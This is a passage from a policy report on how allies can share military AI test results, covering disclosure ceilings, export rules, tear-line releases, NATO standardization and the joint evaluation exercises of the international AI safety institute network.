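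### Why a memorandum may not be enough

A memorandum permits cooperation in general, but each country's law governs what its officials may disclose. The US National Disclosure Policy sets a ceiling for each foreign country in each category of classified military information. Officials may release material up to that ceiling if the recipient will protect it about as well as the United States does, if the benefit to the United States at least equals the value of the information, and if the release contains only what its purpose requires. Releasing anything above the ceiling requires an exception from a committee of several departments.

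The policy also categorizes equipment in development separately from equipment already adopted for service, so a country might be able to receive Secret results about a fielded drone but not about its prototype. These categories are harder to apply to AI, because developers may keep retraining a model after a force has fielded it, and officials then have to decide which category the new version belongs in.

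Export law mainly affects companies. Under US arms-export rules, information needed to test, operate or repair a listed weapon can count as technical data. An engineer who explains it to a foreign officer may be exporting it, even if they meet in the United States. The rules exempt some transfers that the US government makes or directs. But the supplier often holds the detailed logs and is the only one who understands why a model failed, so a government that can send a test score may still need permission for the supplier to explain it.

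AUKUS partners face fewer of these obstacles. Since September 2024, approved companies and government bodies in the three countries have been able to exchange many defence items and much technical data without an American licence. Britain and Australia made matching changes to their own rules. The exemption does not cover technologies on an excluded list, and classified material still requires clearances and security controls. The exemption also does not allow a British recipient to pass the data on to Norway.

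Suppose the vehicle-recognition software from the earlier example is American, and that Australia and Germany both ask for its smoke results. Both countries already test equipment with the United States under ITEP. The answers could still differ:

1. Disclosure officials check each country's ceiling. If the result is Secret and Germany's ceiling for that category is Confidential (an invented figure), Germany needs an exception, while Australia may not.
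2. The supplier checks the export rules. Its engineers may be able to explain the failure to approved Australians under the AUKUS exemption, but for Germany they need a licence or a different exemption.
3. If some of the smoke images came from a French drone, France must also agree, because of originator control.

Any one of these checks can stop the exchange, so partners should go through them before they design a test. If they know from the start that Germany can receive only banded results, or that French images will cause trouble, they can record the data in a form they can share, or use different images.

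### How many allies to include

Allies disagree about whether to share test data with all of NATO, with a small group or only in pairs. Each added member contributes more evidence, but also raises the risk of a leak and adds another government that must approve the agreement. The table below combines the earlier invented figures (300 clean trials per member and a 1% yearly chance of a leak per recipient) with a 95% chance that each government approves the agreement within a year. All the chances are independent.

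| Circle | Upper bound on the failure rate | Yearly risk that an item leaks | Chance that all approve within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries | 0.5% | 1% | 90% |
| Five countries | 0.2% | 4% | 77% |
| All 32 NATO members | 0.03% | 27% | 19% |

The first column is too favorable to NATO, because most members have fielded little military AI. If only eight of the 32 contributed trials, the bound would be about 0.12%, but the risk of a leak would still be 27%.

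The best argument for including all of NATO is that any ally may have to fight beside the system being tested. Countries that cannot afford their own test ranges most need other countries' results, and sharing only within a small group could leave them relying on software that their allies know performs poorly in smoke. One common agreement would also be simpler than the 496 needed to link all 32 members in pairs. A NATO-wide group could write its test methods into a STANAG, a standardization agreement that members ratify and then carry out nationally.

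A multinational exercise does not always need a test agreement that includes every participant. In May 2023, twelve allied and partner nations took part in missile-defence tests in Scotland with 24 ships and nearly 4,000 people. The test agreement ITEP lists for this series is between only the United States and the United Kingdom. Joining such an exercise does not automatically give an ally a right to everyone's data, so the partners still have to agree on who receives which data.

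Allies can share more in a small group. The Five Eyes countries have long experience of handling one another's secrets, and AUKUS members also have the export exemption. When officials write one report for a larger group, they can include only what the member with the lowest disclosure ceiling is allowed to see. A small group can exchange the full table of results and the test conditions. But its members may not be the countries that use the system. The Five Eyes memorandum includes New Zealand, which does not fly the F-35, but not the Netherlands, which does.

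Bilateral agreements are the fastest to set up and the easiest to control. Two countries can choose one system, agree on exactly what each will receive, and stop if either breaks the terms. This makes them a good choice for a first trial or for very sensitive material. But what the two countries learn tends to stay between them. Twelve bilateral memorandums connect the United States to twelve partners, but connecting those partners to one another would take another 66 bilateral agreements, or one agreement that they all sign.

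Detailed AI results are usually best shared among the allies that operate the same system, whichever alliances they belong to. These allies need the data most, their trials are the most likely to be comparable, and many will already be cleared to know how the system works. Other allies can receive a short statement of the conditions in which they should not rely on the system. Existing agreements only partly work this way. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States test the F-35 under one agreement, while the Netherlands tests it under another. Both allow testing at the same air base in California, but neither automatically gives the Dutch and the Australians each other's results.

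## Release rules taken from intelligence sharing

A test agreement allows partners to exchange data, but someone still has to approve each report that crosses a border. Intelligence services routinely make these decisions, and they have detailed rules for giving an ally a warning it can act on without revealing the source. The best documented rules come from NATO and from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. NATO's security rules would cover a test report that a member put into the alliance's channels, but no public directive appears to adapt any of these rules to AI testing.

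### Control after the report has left

Originator control binds the recipient through the third-party rule: ask before passing the report to anyone outside the agreed circle.

The 2003 security agreement between the European Union and NATO, published by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, bars each organisation from disclosing the other's classified material to third parties without the originator's consent. It gives advance consent for the receiving side to pass material to NATO members, and to other EU states that have joined NATO's Partnership for Peace and hold a valid security agreement with the alliance. Cyprus and Malta entered the EU in 2004 without belonging to the partnership, so the advance consent did not cover them.

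Partners in an AI test could also give standing consent for their results to be shared with one another. For instance, a clause in both F-35 test agreements could let the Netherlands and Australia see each other's results without a new request each time. The partners would still need security arrangements with one another, and these are only a first step. Under the arrangement between NATO and Moldova, for example, officials still decide which documents Moldova sees.

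The originator of a report also keeps control over any content copied into other documents. Suppose the fictional army from the smoke example sends its full table to Denmark. If a Danish planner copies the smoke score into a brigade order, the brigade needs the army's permission before showing that part of the order to its Dutch battalion. Planners therefore need a version they can quote freely.

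### Countries, groups and people

In the United States, the originator of an intelligence report chooses its markings. ODNI's *ICD 710* instructs originators to use the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive limits on circulation. These are separate decisions, so a Secret report may go to five countries and an unclassified report may be limited to one project team.

NATO (2002) gives an example of each kind of circulation marking in its rules for unclassified information. "Releasable to OSCE" allows a document to be shared with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. "EF 2000 Project ONLY" restricts commercial information to people working on the Eurofighter aircraft. The Eurofighter marking is a good model for AI because it defines the group by the equipment its members share. A similar marking would let results circulate among users of the army's vehicle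 recogniser, who need them most.

A need-to-know list specifies which people or posts may see the information within the countries or organisations named in a marking. For the smoke results, Denmark's list might include the brigade's operations staff, its drone crews and the national test centre. It might leave out procurement officials who are comparing the software with a rival product, since the supplier would be reluctant to cooperate if its test scores were used in a competition.

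Classification systems differ between allies, so they need to agree on how each will store and handle a document as well as how to mark it. NATO, for example, has four levels of classification, from Restricted to Cosmic Top Secret, but the United States has no Restricted level of its own.

### A tear line under a test report

On a paper report, a tear line marked off the part that an office could tear away and share with more people. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive, defines a modern tearline as a portion that gives the substance of a more sensitive report without identifying its sources, methods or other operational details. The tearline has looser limits on circulation and, where possible, a lower classification. Agencies must attach one to most originator-controlled reports that contain information about threats.

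The text below the line has to be consistent with the original. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) extends this rule to every sanitised version, and to confidence levels and the language of probability as well as facts and judgements. An agency may leave out how it knows something, as long as it doesn't make a doubtful claim sound certain.

The army could divide its smoke report like this:

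| | Full report | Below the tear line |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 61 of 100 vehicles recognised in smoke; 859 of 900 in ordinary conditions | In smoke, use a human observer as well as the software |
| Confidence | 95% interval of 51% to 70% for smoke | High confidence that the software is much less reliable in smoke |
| Configuration | Model version, camera, altitude and settings | A code for the version tested |
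| Method | Smoke types, camera positions and images of the failures | Field trial with real vehicles |
| Validity | The version tested | Until a later version passes a retest in smoke |

The consistency rule is another reason to reject the bare pass-or-fail statement, because someone who read only that statement would believe something about smoke that the full report contradicts.

### One release from request to receipt

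Suppose a Danish brigade will start working beside the army's drones next month and has not yet received any test results. Its staff ask the Danish test centre, which writes to the army's contact office for such requests. Each American intelligence agency must name such a contact. Under ODNI's procedure, a request states how the information will be used, who will read it, and whether the request is routine or urgent. The Danes write that they want to decide when to post observers, that 11 staff officers and the drone crews will read the answer, and that the request is routine.

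American agencies must generally answer each other's routine requests within seven calendar days. They must answer urgent requests, which involve an imminent threat to Americans or the United States, within 24 hours. These deadlines don't automatically apply to requests from allies, and it is unclear how often the agencies meet them. A test agreement could adopt similar deadlines.

On the first day, a test engineer reads the full report and lists what would help an attacker. A release officer, who has the authority to approve disclosure to foreign governments, checks what Denmark may receive and what it already has. They need to work together because the release officer may not notice that the Danes could work out the smoke score by subtraction, and the engineer, who may notice, cannot approve or refuse the release.

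They find that 20 of the smoke trials used video from a French drone, so they ask France for permission. France lets them release the conclusion but not the video, which is enough because the text below the tear line contains no images.

ODNI lets the requester propose wording, but the originator must approve it. The Danes want the warning to cover "smoke or dust". The engineer strikes out "dust" because the army never tested the software in dusty conditions.

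On the sixth day the release officer approves the text and marks it Restricted and releasable to Denmark. The covering note limits the text's use to planning and operations with these drones, names the permitted readers, and forbids passing the text on or loading it into an AI service outside the approved network. The Danish registry logs the document, acknowledges receipt and distributes it. The army records who received the document so that it can send them a correction if a later test changes the result.

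Two weeks later the brigade asks whether thin smoke is as big a problem as thick smoke. The army refuses to answer because an attacker would also want to know how much smoke is enough. Under the American procedure, the army would have to justify the refusal, and the requester could appeal to the head of the originating agency. If the agencies still disagreed, their heads could take the dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

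Allies have no common superior to settle a dispute over a refused release. Denmark's defence minister can complain to their counterpart in the originating country, but few ministers will want to spend a meeting on a detail such as smoke density. The partners could name a senior official on each side in the test agreement and give them a week to resolve any refusal. The originator would keep its veto, but an official senior to the release officer would have to defend it.

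### When the conclusion is the secret

An intelligence agency can warn an ally that an attack is planned for Tuesday without revealing that the information came from a tapped telephone, and the warning keeps most of its value. In a test report, the finding itself may need protection. Even if an army removes every image and all mention of the camera and settings, an enemy who reads the finding still learns that smoke works against the system.

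One way around this is to release an instruction without the finding behind it. The army could advise the Danes to post an observer whenever visibility falls below 500 metres. The instruction covers fog, heavy rain and dust as well as smoke, so a reader who obtains it cannot be sure which one causes the trouble.

This secrecy has drawbacks. Suppose visibility drops below 500 metres on nine days in a month, and smoke is the cause on only three. The brigade will then post extra observers on six days only to protect the secret. Crews who don't know the reason for the rule may also be more likely to ignore it when short-staffed. If the brigade later fits a different camera, it will not know whether the rule still applies.

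The instruction also has to pass ODNI's consistency test. The army may recommend caution in all poor visibility, but it may not imply that the software failed in fog, because it has no result showing that. Some weaknesses can't be disguised this way. An instruction specific enough to protect a patrol boat from the striped sheet would have to describe the sheet or something very like it.

### Results that expire

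A test result can go out of date as soon as someone updates the model, because the update may fix the known weakness or introduce a new one. Intelligence also goes out of date, and ODNI has two rules for this that would suit test reports. Tear lines written for national terrorism alerts must state how long their content applies, if the agency knows. Agencies must also tell recipients promptly when they change their assessment of a source's credibility.

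When an AI evaluation result expires should depend more on the software version than on the date, and also on whether the result clears the software for use or warns against it. A clearance should lapse with every update unless the owner can show that the change does not affect the result, because people may die if they trust an outdated clearance. An outdated warning does less harm, since the brigade just uses some observers it doesn't need, so a warning should stand until a new version passes a retest.

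Slow release can make a shared test result useless. Suppose the supplier updates the software every six weeks and the army needs the first two weeks to test each version. If release takes a week, the Danes have three weeks to use the result before the next update. If it takes 60 days, the result arrives about a month after that version is replaced.

Notifying allies of every update also reveals how often the army retrains its model and when it has fixed a problem. The army could limit the notices to updates that cancel or change a released result.

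### Whose result is it?

Originator control works best when each piece of information has one clear owner, which is harder to establish with AI. Suppose Denmark, France and Norway supply images to train a vehicle recogniser, a company builds it, and the Netherlands tests it. An editor can delete a paragraph of French information from an ordinary report, but a trained model has no separate French section to remove, and the French images may have influenced every result.

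If every contributor counts as an originator, any of them can block a release. But if only the tester does, the Dutch could tell six other countries how badly the software recognises French tanks without France's consent. The partners should settle this before they pool the images. A reasonable rule would make the tester the originator of the results, but let each contributor veto any release that describes its own equipment or reproduces its images.

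AI assistants that answer questions from allied files raise a related problem. An answer might draw on three reports, the first releasable to Denmark and France, the second to Denmark and Norway, and the third to France and Norway. Each country may read only two of the reports, so none of them may read the combined answer.

ODNI's tear-line directive calls for machine-readable markings so that software can route documents. If an AI assistant records which documents it used for an answer, software could also use these markings to find which countries are allowed to see all of them. If developers trained the assistant on the files themselves, there may be no such record for a given answer.

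Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* reports remarks by Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who directs intelligence policy at NATO, at a conference in Colorado on 4 May 2026. He said that sharing AI-processed data involves asking "whose model produced it, on what training data", with what documented assumptions and with what usable level of confidence. He described two allies that train models on their own imagery, with their own labels, and then send contradictory reports to a NATO commander, who has no agreed basis for choosing between them.

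Lynch wanted agreed standards for documenting models, attributing their products and deciding how much confidence a commander needs before acting. The documentation would need to include evaluation results to be of much use. His example also supports sharing test data, because even if both models' outputs carry 90% confidence, the commander still needs to know how often each model is right at that level.

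His remark about "exceptions and workarounds" is weaker evidence because it concerned commercial data, not test reports. But he also said it was difficult to work across 32 national classification systems, and test reports would have to pass through the same systems. He asked for new classification guides, data-use policies, contract frameworks and releasability rules, which he called "unglamorous work". He expected the next three years to determine whether NATO sets standards for AI before the technology outpaces them.

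Press accounts of the speech differ on what Lynch asked for. Defense News reported that he wanted one common AI model for commercial and national partners across the alliance. A single model would give every ally the same weaknesses. Breaking Defense quoted him as asking for "common AI model documentation", a far smaller request that fits better with the rest of what he said.

### Writing for release from the start

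The 2017 ODNI directive favours planning the shareable version of a report before writing begins, rather than sanitising the full report when somebody asks for it. Under it, authors should learn their readers' needs and classification limits, and use the lowest-classified source when several offer similar information of similar credibility. Agencies should also, when appropriate, prioritise sharing their products with Five Eyes and NATO partners. An earlier version of the directive, ODNI's *ICD 208* from 2008, encouraged agencies to write a basic report without the most restricted material and to note on it that a fuller one existed.

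A test team can start even earlier, because it creates its own evidence. The army could film the smoke trials with its own cameras, so it would not need to ask France for permission. It could also set the width of its performance bands before the first trial, so that nobody could move the edge of a band later to make a poor score look respectable. With the wording half written and the permissions already granted, the release might take a day instead of six.

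The first reason for caution is that the army can't take back a release. A warning that is harmless today may become dangerous when an enemy combines it with next year's reports. Testers who know that 32 countries will read their work may also write more vaguely, which will hurt the army's own crews if the vague version is the only one. An enemy who sees the note about a fuller version will also learn that there is more to steal.

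Governments are becoming resistant to sharing data "beyond what is immediately relevant", according to one expert quoted by CEPA, a think tank that held workshops and interviews with NATO officials, outside experts and companies. CEPA also describes mistrust among NATO governments outside the Five Eyes. If this is right, governments may write many documents for release and still be unwilling to send them.

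There may also be no approved network to send them on. CEPA reports that the AUKUS partners have no common accreditation standard, meaning an agreed assurance that each handles data safely. As a result, it says, they cannot exchange even the least sensitive data, turn on their cameras in online meetings or work on the same document. The three countries exchanged AI models during their 2023 trials, so these limits can't apply to all their work. They probably apply to everyday office systems, which officials would use to draft and discuss a release.

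In the 2017 directive's ranking of principles, knowing the reader comes first, the quality of the analysis second, and preparing a product for wider use third. For a test report, this suggests that the full version should contain everything the army's engineers and crews need, however sensitive, and that the release version should be a separate text.

The army should write the warning about smoke for release from the start, because anyone who fights beside the drones may need it at short notice. It can hold back the failure images and the smoke densities until there has been a specific request and a careful review.

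Allies could also borrow the American rule on threat reports and require every closely held test report with a safety finding to come with a warning that can be released to allies. An exemption would need a senior official's approval. Without such a rule, an ally would learn of a safety finding only if it asked the right question, and the Danes can hardly ask whether the software performs poorly in smoke if nobody has told them it was tested there.

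## Agreeing definitions and report formats through NATO

Test results can mislead allies that count successes differently, because two countries may report the same score for systems that behave quite differently. According to NATO's *Standardization*, the alliance set up its first standards agency in 1951, and its members have since agreed on hundreds of standards, including tests for ammunition and formats for sharing intelligence. NATO appears to have no public standard for testing AI or reporting the results.

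### Two scores of 90%

Suppose Denmark and Norway each test software that detects small boats, and each reports a score of 90%. Denmark means that its software found 90% of the boats that passed, while Norway means that 90% of its software's alarms were for real boats.

| | Denmark | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Boats that passed | 300 | 450 |
| Alarms | 900 | 300 |
| Alarms that were real boats | 270 | 270 |
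| Share of boats found | **90%** | 60% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 30% | **90%** |

A Danish crew will be alerted to nearly every boat but will also have to respond to 630 false alarms. A Norwegian crew can trust an alarm, but four boats in ten will go undetected. Combining the two scores gives 540 successes out of 600, which is still 90% but doesn't show how either system performs.

The two countries might even be using the same model. A detector typically gives each possible boat a confidence score and raises an alarm if that score is above a chosen threshold. If Norway lowered its threshold, its software would find more boats and raise more false alarms. The threshold is therefore part of the configuration, and an evaluation score reported without it is hard to interpret.

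The unit of counting can make as much difference. If each boat appears in 20 video frames, software that recognises it in only 11% of frames will still catch about 90% of boats at least once, assuming the frames are independent. (Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower.) A test team counting frames could honestly report 11%, while another counting boats could report 90% from the same recording.

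Weather can also change a score. The boat camera in the first section detected 99% of boats in clear daylight and 72% with the sun low behind them. A navy that ran a third of its trials in low sun and the rest in clear daylight would report 90%, while one that tested only on clear days would report 99%. If both report each condition separately, an ally can reweight the results for its own waters. An ally that has low sun a tenth of the time should expect about 96%.

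The earlier pooling calculation required the same configuration and conditions, but the task and scoring must also match. If the scoring differs, allies need the underlying counts because a percentage alone is of little use.

Matching all four is harder for AI than for most equipment. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for American government test teams, warns that small changes in input can alter a model's output, that the output depends in complex ways on the training data, and that developers change configurations quickly. According to the guidebook, these factors make it hard to generalise from particular tests even within one programme. Generalising is harder still for an ally with different cameras and a different coastline.

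Human operators complicate the comparison further. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman et al., 2024) describes a system whose algorithm is right 95% of the time but whose operators struggle to correct its mistakes. In use, it may be less reliable than a system with better teamwork and an algorithm that is right 90% of the time. If, for example, operators catch one in ten of the first algorithm's errors and three in four of the second's, the remaining error rates are 4.5% and 2.5%. This calculation ignores cases where operators overrule a correct answer.

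That effect is hard to measure. Testers can run an algorithm on a huge number of images, but Helmer and colleagues note that for most systems testers might get tens of human participants at best. Two allies could therefore agree closely about a model but have only a rough idea of how either country's crews perform with it.

### From proposal to STANAG

A STANAG records only the members' agreement on a standard. The standard, which contains the technical content, is usually a separate publication. NATO (2022) sets out the procedure for producing both.

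Anyone with an interest can propose a standard by describing the need, the effect on allied forces' ability to work together, a solution and the urgency. NATO staff then ask members whether they see the same need and have the people to do the work. If the answers are discouraging, the responsible committee can drop the proposal. A summit can also order a standard, and members then only have to settle how to meet the need because they have already accepted it.

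The committee next gives a working group a task, a deadline and the criteria that the document must meet before publication. Before drafting a new standard, the group must look for a suitable one from outside NATO, then for a NATO standard it could modify, and then for a civilian standards body that might develop one jointly. If none of these works, a custodian prepares drafts and circulates them until the group agrees on one.

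Members then decide whether to ratify the standard. A country can promise to implement it now or at a later date, with or without reservations. It can also refuse to ratify or decline to take part. If the responses meet the committee's criteria and nobody has objected, the NATO Standardization Office gives members ten working days to raise a final objection. If none arrives, the office publishes the STANAG. An objection sends the matter back to the committee.

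After ratifying a NATO standard on AI test reports, each defence ministry would still have to rewrite its test rules, put the format into contracts with suppliers and train its testers. Members report their progress on implementing standards through an electronic tool and can revise their responses at any time.

Reservations matter especially in a standard meant for comparison. If Denmark ratified the standard but reserved the right not to state its alarm threshold, Norway could not tell whether the two countries' scores came from comparable settings. Allies would need to check the reservations as well as the results before pooling anything.

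NATO also issues standardization recommendations (STANRECs), which carry no obligation and which members approve by not objecting. NATO's rules limit STANRECs to equipment and to useful practices unrelated to interoperability, its term for the ability of forces to act together effectively. A test-report template could be a STANREC if it were meant only to spread good test practice, but one meant to help allies connect their AI systems would seem to call for a STANAG.

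### Two years for a standard, six weeks for a model

Agreeing a STANAG can take two years even when the team can adapt existing commercial specifications. techUK's *The 18-Month Train* (2026), a guest article by a participant, describes how a NATO project on military 5G began in February 2024 and won ratification of its first standard, STANAG 5665, in February 2026. The team wanted to replace what the article calls 20-year cycles with 18-month ones. Counting from the project's start, it missed that target by about six months. AI testing has fewer settled specifications to adapt, so two years looks like an optimistic estimate for a STANAG in that field.

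If the fictional army's supplier updated the vehicle recogniser every six weeks, it would release about 17 versions in the two years that the 5G standard took. NATO normally reviews a standard at least every five years, and the supplier would release about 43 versions in that time.

This gap matters less for definitions than for lists of required measurements. The definition of a false alarm can stay the same through all 43 updates, but a list of measurements may become inadequate when the kind of system changes. For example, a form designed for image recognition has no place to record which tools an AI agent could use or what information it had stored from the previous week. The American guidebook has the same problem, and its first edition leaves the emerging issues of testing generative AI, which produces text, images or code, to later releases.

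NATO has tried to set standards faster. According to its covering letter, the edition of the rules that introduced the current procedure cut the formal decisions needed for a STANAG from four to three and added a fast track for urgent needs. The fast track has the same phases but shorter deadlines, and a standard made this way gets its first review within two years. The fast track still requires consensus, so it cannot help much when members disagree about what they are willing to reveal.

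A slow committee can also leave a draft unresolved for a year after the ratification deadline. The Standardization Office sends a warning after six months without action and withdraws the draft only after another six months. The vehicle recogniser could go through eight more versions in that year.

### What NATO has for AI

In October 2022 NATO defence ministers established the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, to which each member nominates one expert. Its mandate includes collecting information and sharing it with allies. According to NATO, this information comes from the Board's toolkits and its work on responsible AI inside NATO's own bodies, where project leaders periodically assess their own compliance with the alliance's principles. Members may use this information if they wish, but they are not asked under the mandate to submit their own test results.

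The Board's main product was to be a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO (2023) announced that work had begun on 7 February and was due to finish by the end of that year. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*, updated on 9 November 2026, lists the Board's first meeting but not the finished standard, and the Board's mandate still refers to compliance with it "once issued". NATO therefore appears not to have issued the standard publicly, almost three years after the deadline, though an internal version may exist.

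Even a finished certificate would not make Denmark's and Norway's scores comparable. The mandate describes a process standard, which would cover how an organisation develops and controls its AI, so two projects could both follow a sound process and still count boats differently.

Some of the Board's less formal work may have gone further. In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, who directed responsible AI at the Pentagon, said that his team and NATO had jointly developed a version of the American responsible-AI toolkit, an interactive checklist for people who manage AI projects. The NATO version was not public. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* reports that he hoped allies would align their processes so that one country might accept another's certification of a model without repeating it. That would save a great deal of testing,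 but only if the country accepting the certification trusted its partner's judgement, and the partner may have certified the model for a different use.

NATO's 2024 AI strategy also calls for assessment templates and a baseline recommendation of best practices in testing and certifying AI. Neither appears to be public yet.

NATO's research groups work more directly on making results comparable. The Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO RTG SAS-SCI-207*, a Belgian project page, describes a group that is developing a repeatable way to assess and compare language models for military use across NATO countries. The group runs from January 2025 to January 2028. The Turkish Ministry of National Defence's *NATO IST Paneli Devam Eden/Planlanan Faaliyetler* lists other groups, including one on AI assurance and security and one on AI adoption for interoperability, both due to end in 2027. It also lists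 a group on exchanging machine-learning models that runs until 2028.

This kind of research can become a standard. The same Turkish list includes the NATO Wireless Communications Standards Project, which apparently led to STANAG 5665. But if the language-model group finishes on time in January 2028 and its framework then takes two years to become a STANAG, allies will receive a standard in early 2030 based on research that began in 2025.

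Meanwhile, NATO's innovation range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first testing and evaluation campaign in March 2026. In July, the alliance announced a marketplace for counter-drone systems it describes as "NATO-tested". Buyers need to know what the tests behind that label measured. If one range flies three drones at a system on a clear day and another flies thirty at dusk, the same label will cover very different levels of performance.

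### A test report that allies could share

The closest templates for a common report are American. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a presentation by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), divides testing into four frameworks. The first covers the AI model and its data, and the second covers the model inside a larger system, including security and compatibility. The third tests whether the system helps people understand a situation and decide what to do, and the fourth tests the whole capability in realistic missions against realistic adversaries.

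A report should state which of these levels it covers, because a good score at one level does not guarantee a good score at the next. A vehicle recogniser may do well on stored images but fail when the drone's radio link compresses the video. Even a recogniser that handles compressed video may not help a crew that has learned to ignore its alarms.

The proposed template below draws on these frameworks and the guidebook's concerns. The entries use the fictional army's smoke tests, with some details added. "Users" are allies that operate the same system.

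| Field | Sample entry | Usually releasable? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether crews can rely on the software to recognise armoured vehicles | Yes |
| Level of test | Model and drone together, without operators | Yes |
| Task and unit | One trial is one vehicle, in view for 30 seconds | Yes |
| Scoring rule | Success means the right label within 30 seconds; false alarms have their own count | Yes |
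| Configuration | Model version, alarm threshold, camera, altitude | Code only; details to users |
| Test data | Field trials, with no footage from the training set | This statement, but no footage |
| Conditions | Clear day, overcast, dusk, rain, smoke | Broad names, after a check |
| Results | Successes, trials and intervals for each condition | Bands; counts to users |
| Human performance | Not tested | Summary; details to users |
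| Limits on use | In smoke, use a human observer as well | Yes |
| Validity | Warning stands until a later version passes a retest in smoke | Yes |
| Tester | Army test centre, independent of the supplier | Yes |

The final column is only a starting point for the release officer. Purpose, scoring and limits on use should normally be safe to share, and sharing them would prevent the confusion between Denmark and Norway. Decisions about configuration and detailed conditions are harder, because allies need this information for pooling but an attacker would want it too.

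The supplier can resolve part of this conflict by assigning a code to each exact combination of model version, settings and equipment. Two allies can then see whether they tested the same configuration without writing down what it was. If the codes differ, they know not to pool the results. They would still need to agree on which changes require a new code, since a supplier might wrongly regard a new camera lens as trivial.

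An empty line for smoke on a fixed form would reveal as much as the deleted row in the earlier example. The army could instead write "no assurance" both for conditions it has not tested and for conditions in which the software did badly. An ally should not rely on the software in either case, and an enemy learns less. But the ally cannot tell whether running its own test would be useful.

The field for test data guards against scores inflated by training on the test images. CDAO advises testers to save data for future use because they will almost certainly divide training and test data incorrectly the first time. An ally that receives a score therefore needs to know whether the model was trained on the test images, even if the ally never sees those images.

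Shared software could standardise some measurements more reliably than written definitions. CDAO's toolkit for testing image classifiers and object detectors uses common protocols for models, data and metrics, and one of its components produces standard test reports directly from the testers' code. If Denmark and Norway scored their trials with the same program, they could not accidentally count different things. But the presentation offers access to people with email addresses from the American government, military or federally funded research centres. Allies could build on the open-source components, or Washington could give them access to the rest.

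### A binding standard or a light template

Warner and Romansky (2026) argue in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* that missing definitions and unreliable data hinder the governance of military AI more than advanced weapons do. They call for common terminology and shared databases. The Danish and Norwegian scores illustrate their point, but a common vocabulary would not be enough by itself, because both countries could accept the same definition of a boat and still test in different weather.

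A binding standard has several advantages. Once ministries have written it into contracts, suppliers have to keep the necessary records, including those that make their product look bad. A STANAG can also set a single date for all allies to switch, since a half-adopted scoring rule would leave them with two incompatible sets of results. A country that has ratified the standard will also find it harder to choose the most flattering measure each time it reports. However, NATO cannot enforce its AI standards, and reservations could remove the fields that make comparison possible.

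Those who prefer a light template can point to a lesson CDAO draws from its work with AI programmes, that a team's starting metrics "will not be the correct metrics for the system". An alliance that spends two years ratifying its first set of metrics could be stuck with the wrong ones. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whose remarks Helmer and colleagues report, considers absolute consensus and complete interoperability between militaries unrealistic, and warns that countries may judge a test standard by who helped to write it. A template that a few test centres revise every few months gives countries less to dispute.

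But a common template soon stops being common if anyone may change it. If Denmark adds a column and Norway drops one, they will again be comparing reports with different fields. The template needs version numbers, an owner and a short list of fields that nobody may change alone.

As a compromise, NATO's rules would let members put the slow-changing definitions in a STANAG and the template in a supporting document, which the responsible committee can approve separately without another round of ratification. The definitions would cover what counts as a trial, a success and a false alarm, and how to calculate an interval. Minor amendments to the standard also need only the committee's approval, while major ones have to go back to members. However, supporting documents exist to help members understand and implement a standard, so a field that appears only in the template would probably not bind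 anyone.

Allies that operate the same system need not wait for NATO to agree on definitions and formats. They can agree on a template under an existing test agreement, use it for a year and remove the fields that nobody fills in. NATO requires its working groups to search for outside standards, including defence standards written by groups of countries. Five allies could therefore submit a template they had already tried in place of a first draft, with a record of which fields their governments had been willing to release.

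## Running joint tests: the experience of the AI safety institutes

The Network, the group of civilian AI safety institutes, has produced the fullest public record of several governments running the same AI tests. Its members ran three joint exercises between late 2024 and mid-2025 and described their mistakes as well as their results. None of the exercises tested a military system, but allied test centres could easily make the same mistakes.

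### Ten members and a new name

The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only four belong to NATO, so the Network could not also be used to share the alliance's secrets.

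In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety institutes" from the name and made Britain the coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The members don't all want the same things from that science. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). (NIST is the American standards agency that houses CAISI.)

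### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, held in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model. One test used school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and two of them used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

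To find out why, the institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. The causes were how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and the limit each had set on response length. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%. Singapore's first result had overstated the model's error rate by a factor of more than two and a half.

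In a second test, the model had to answer questions about short texts. Some questions had no answer, to check whether the model would invent one. This time the gap came from deliberate choices about how much help to give the model.

| Institute | Help given to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
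| US | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

All three scores are right, but they measure different things. The American score is closer to what the model can do when experts use it, and the British score is closer to what a user gets without much effort. An army choosing software for hurried staff officers should care more about the British score, and would be misled if an ally sent it only the American one.

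### One tester, many judges

Singapore ran most of the tests in the second exercise, which the Network reported in February 2025. It gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, prompts in ten languages about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). The other institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts and judged the responses in languages their staff knew well.

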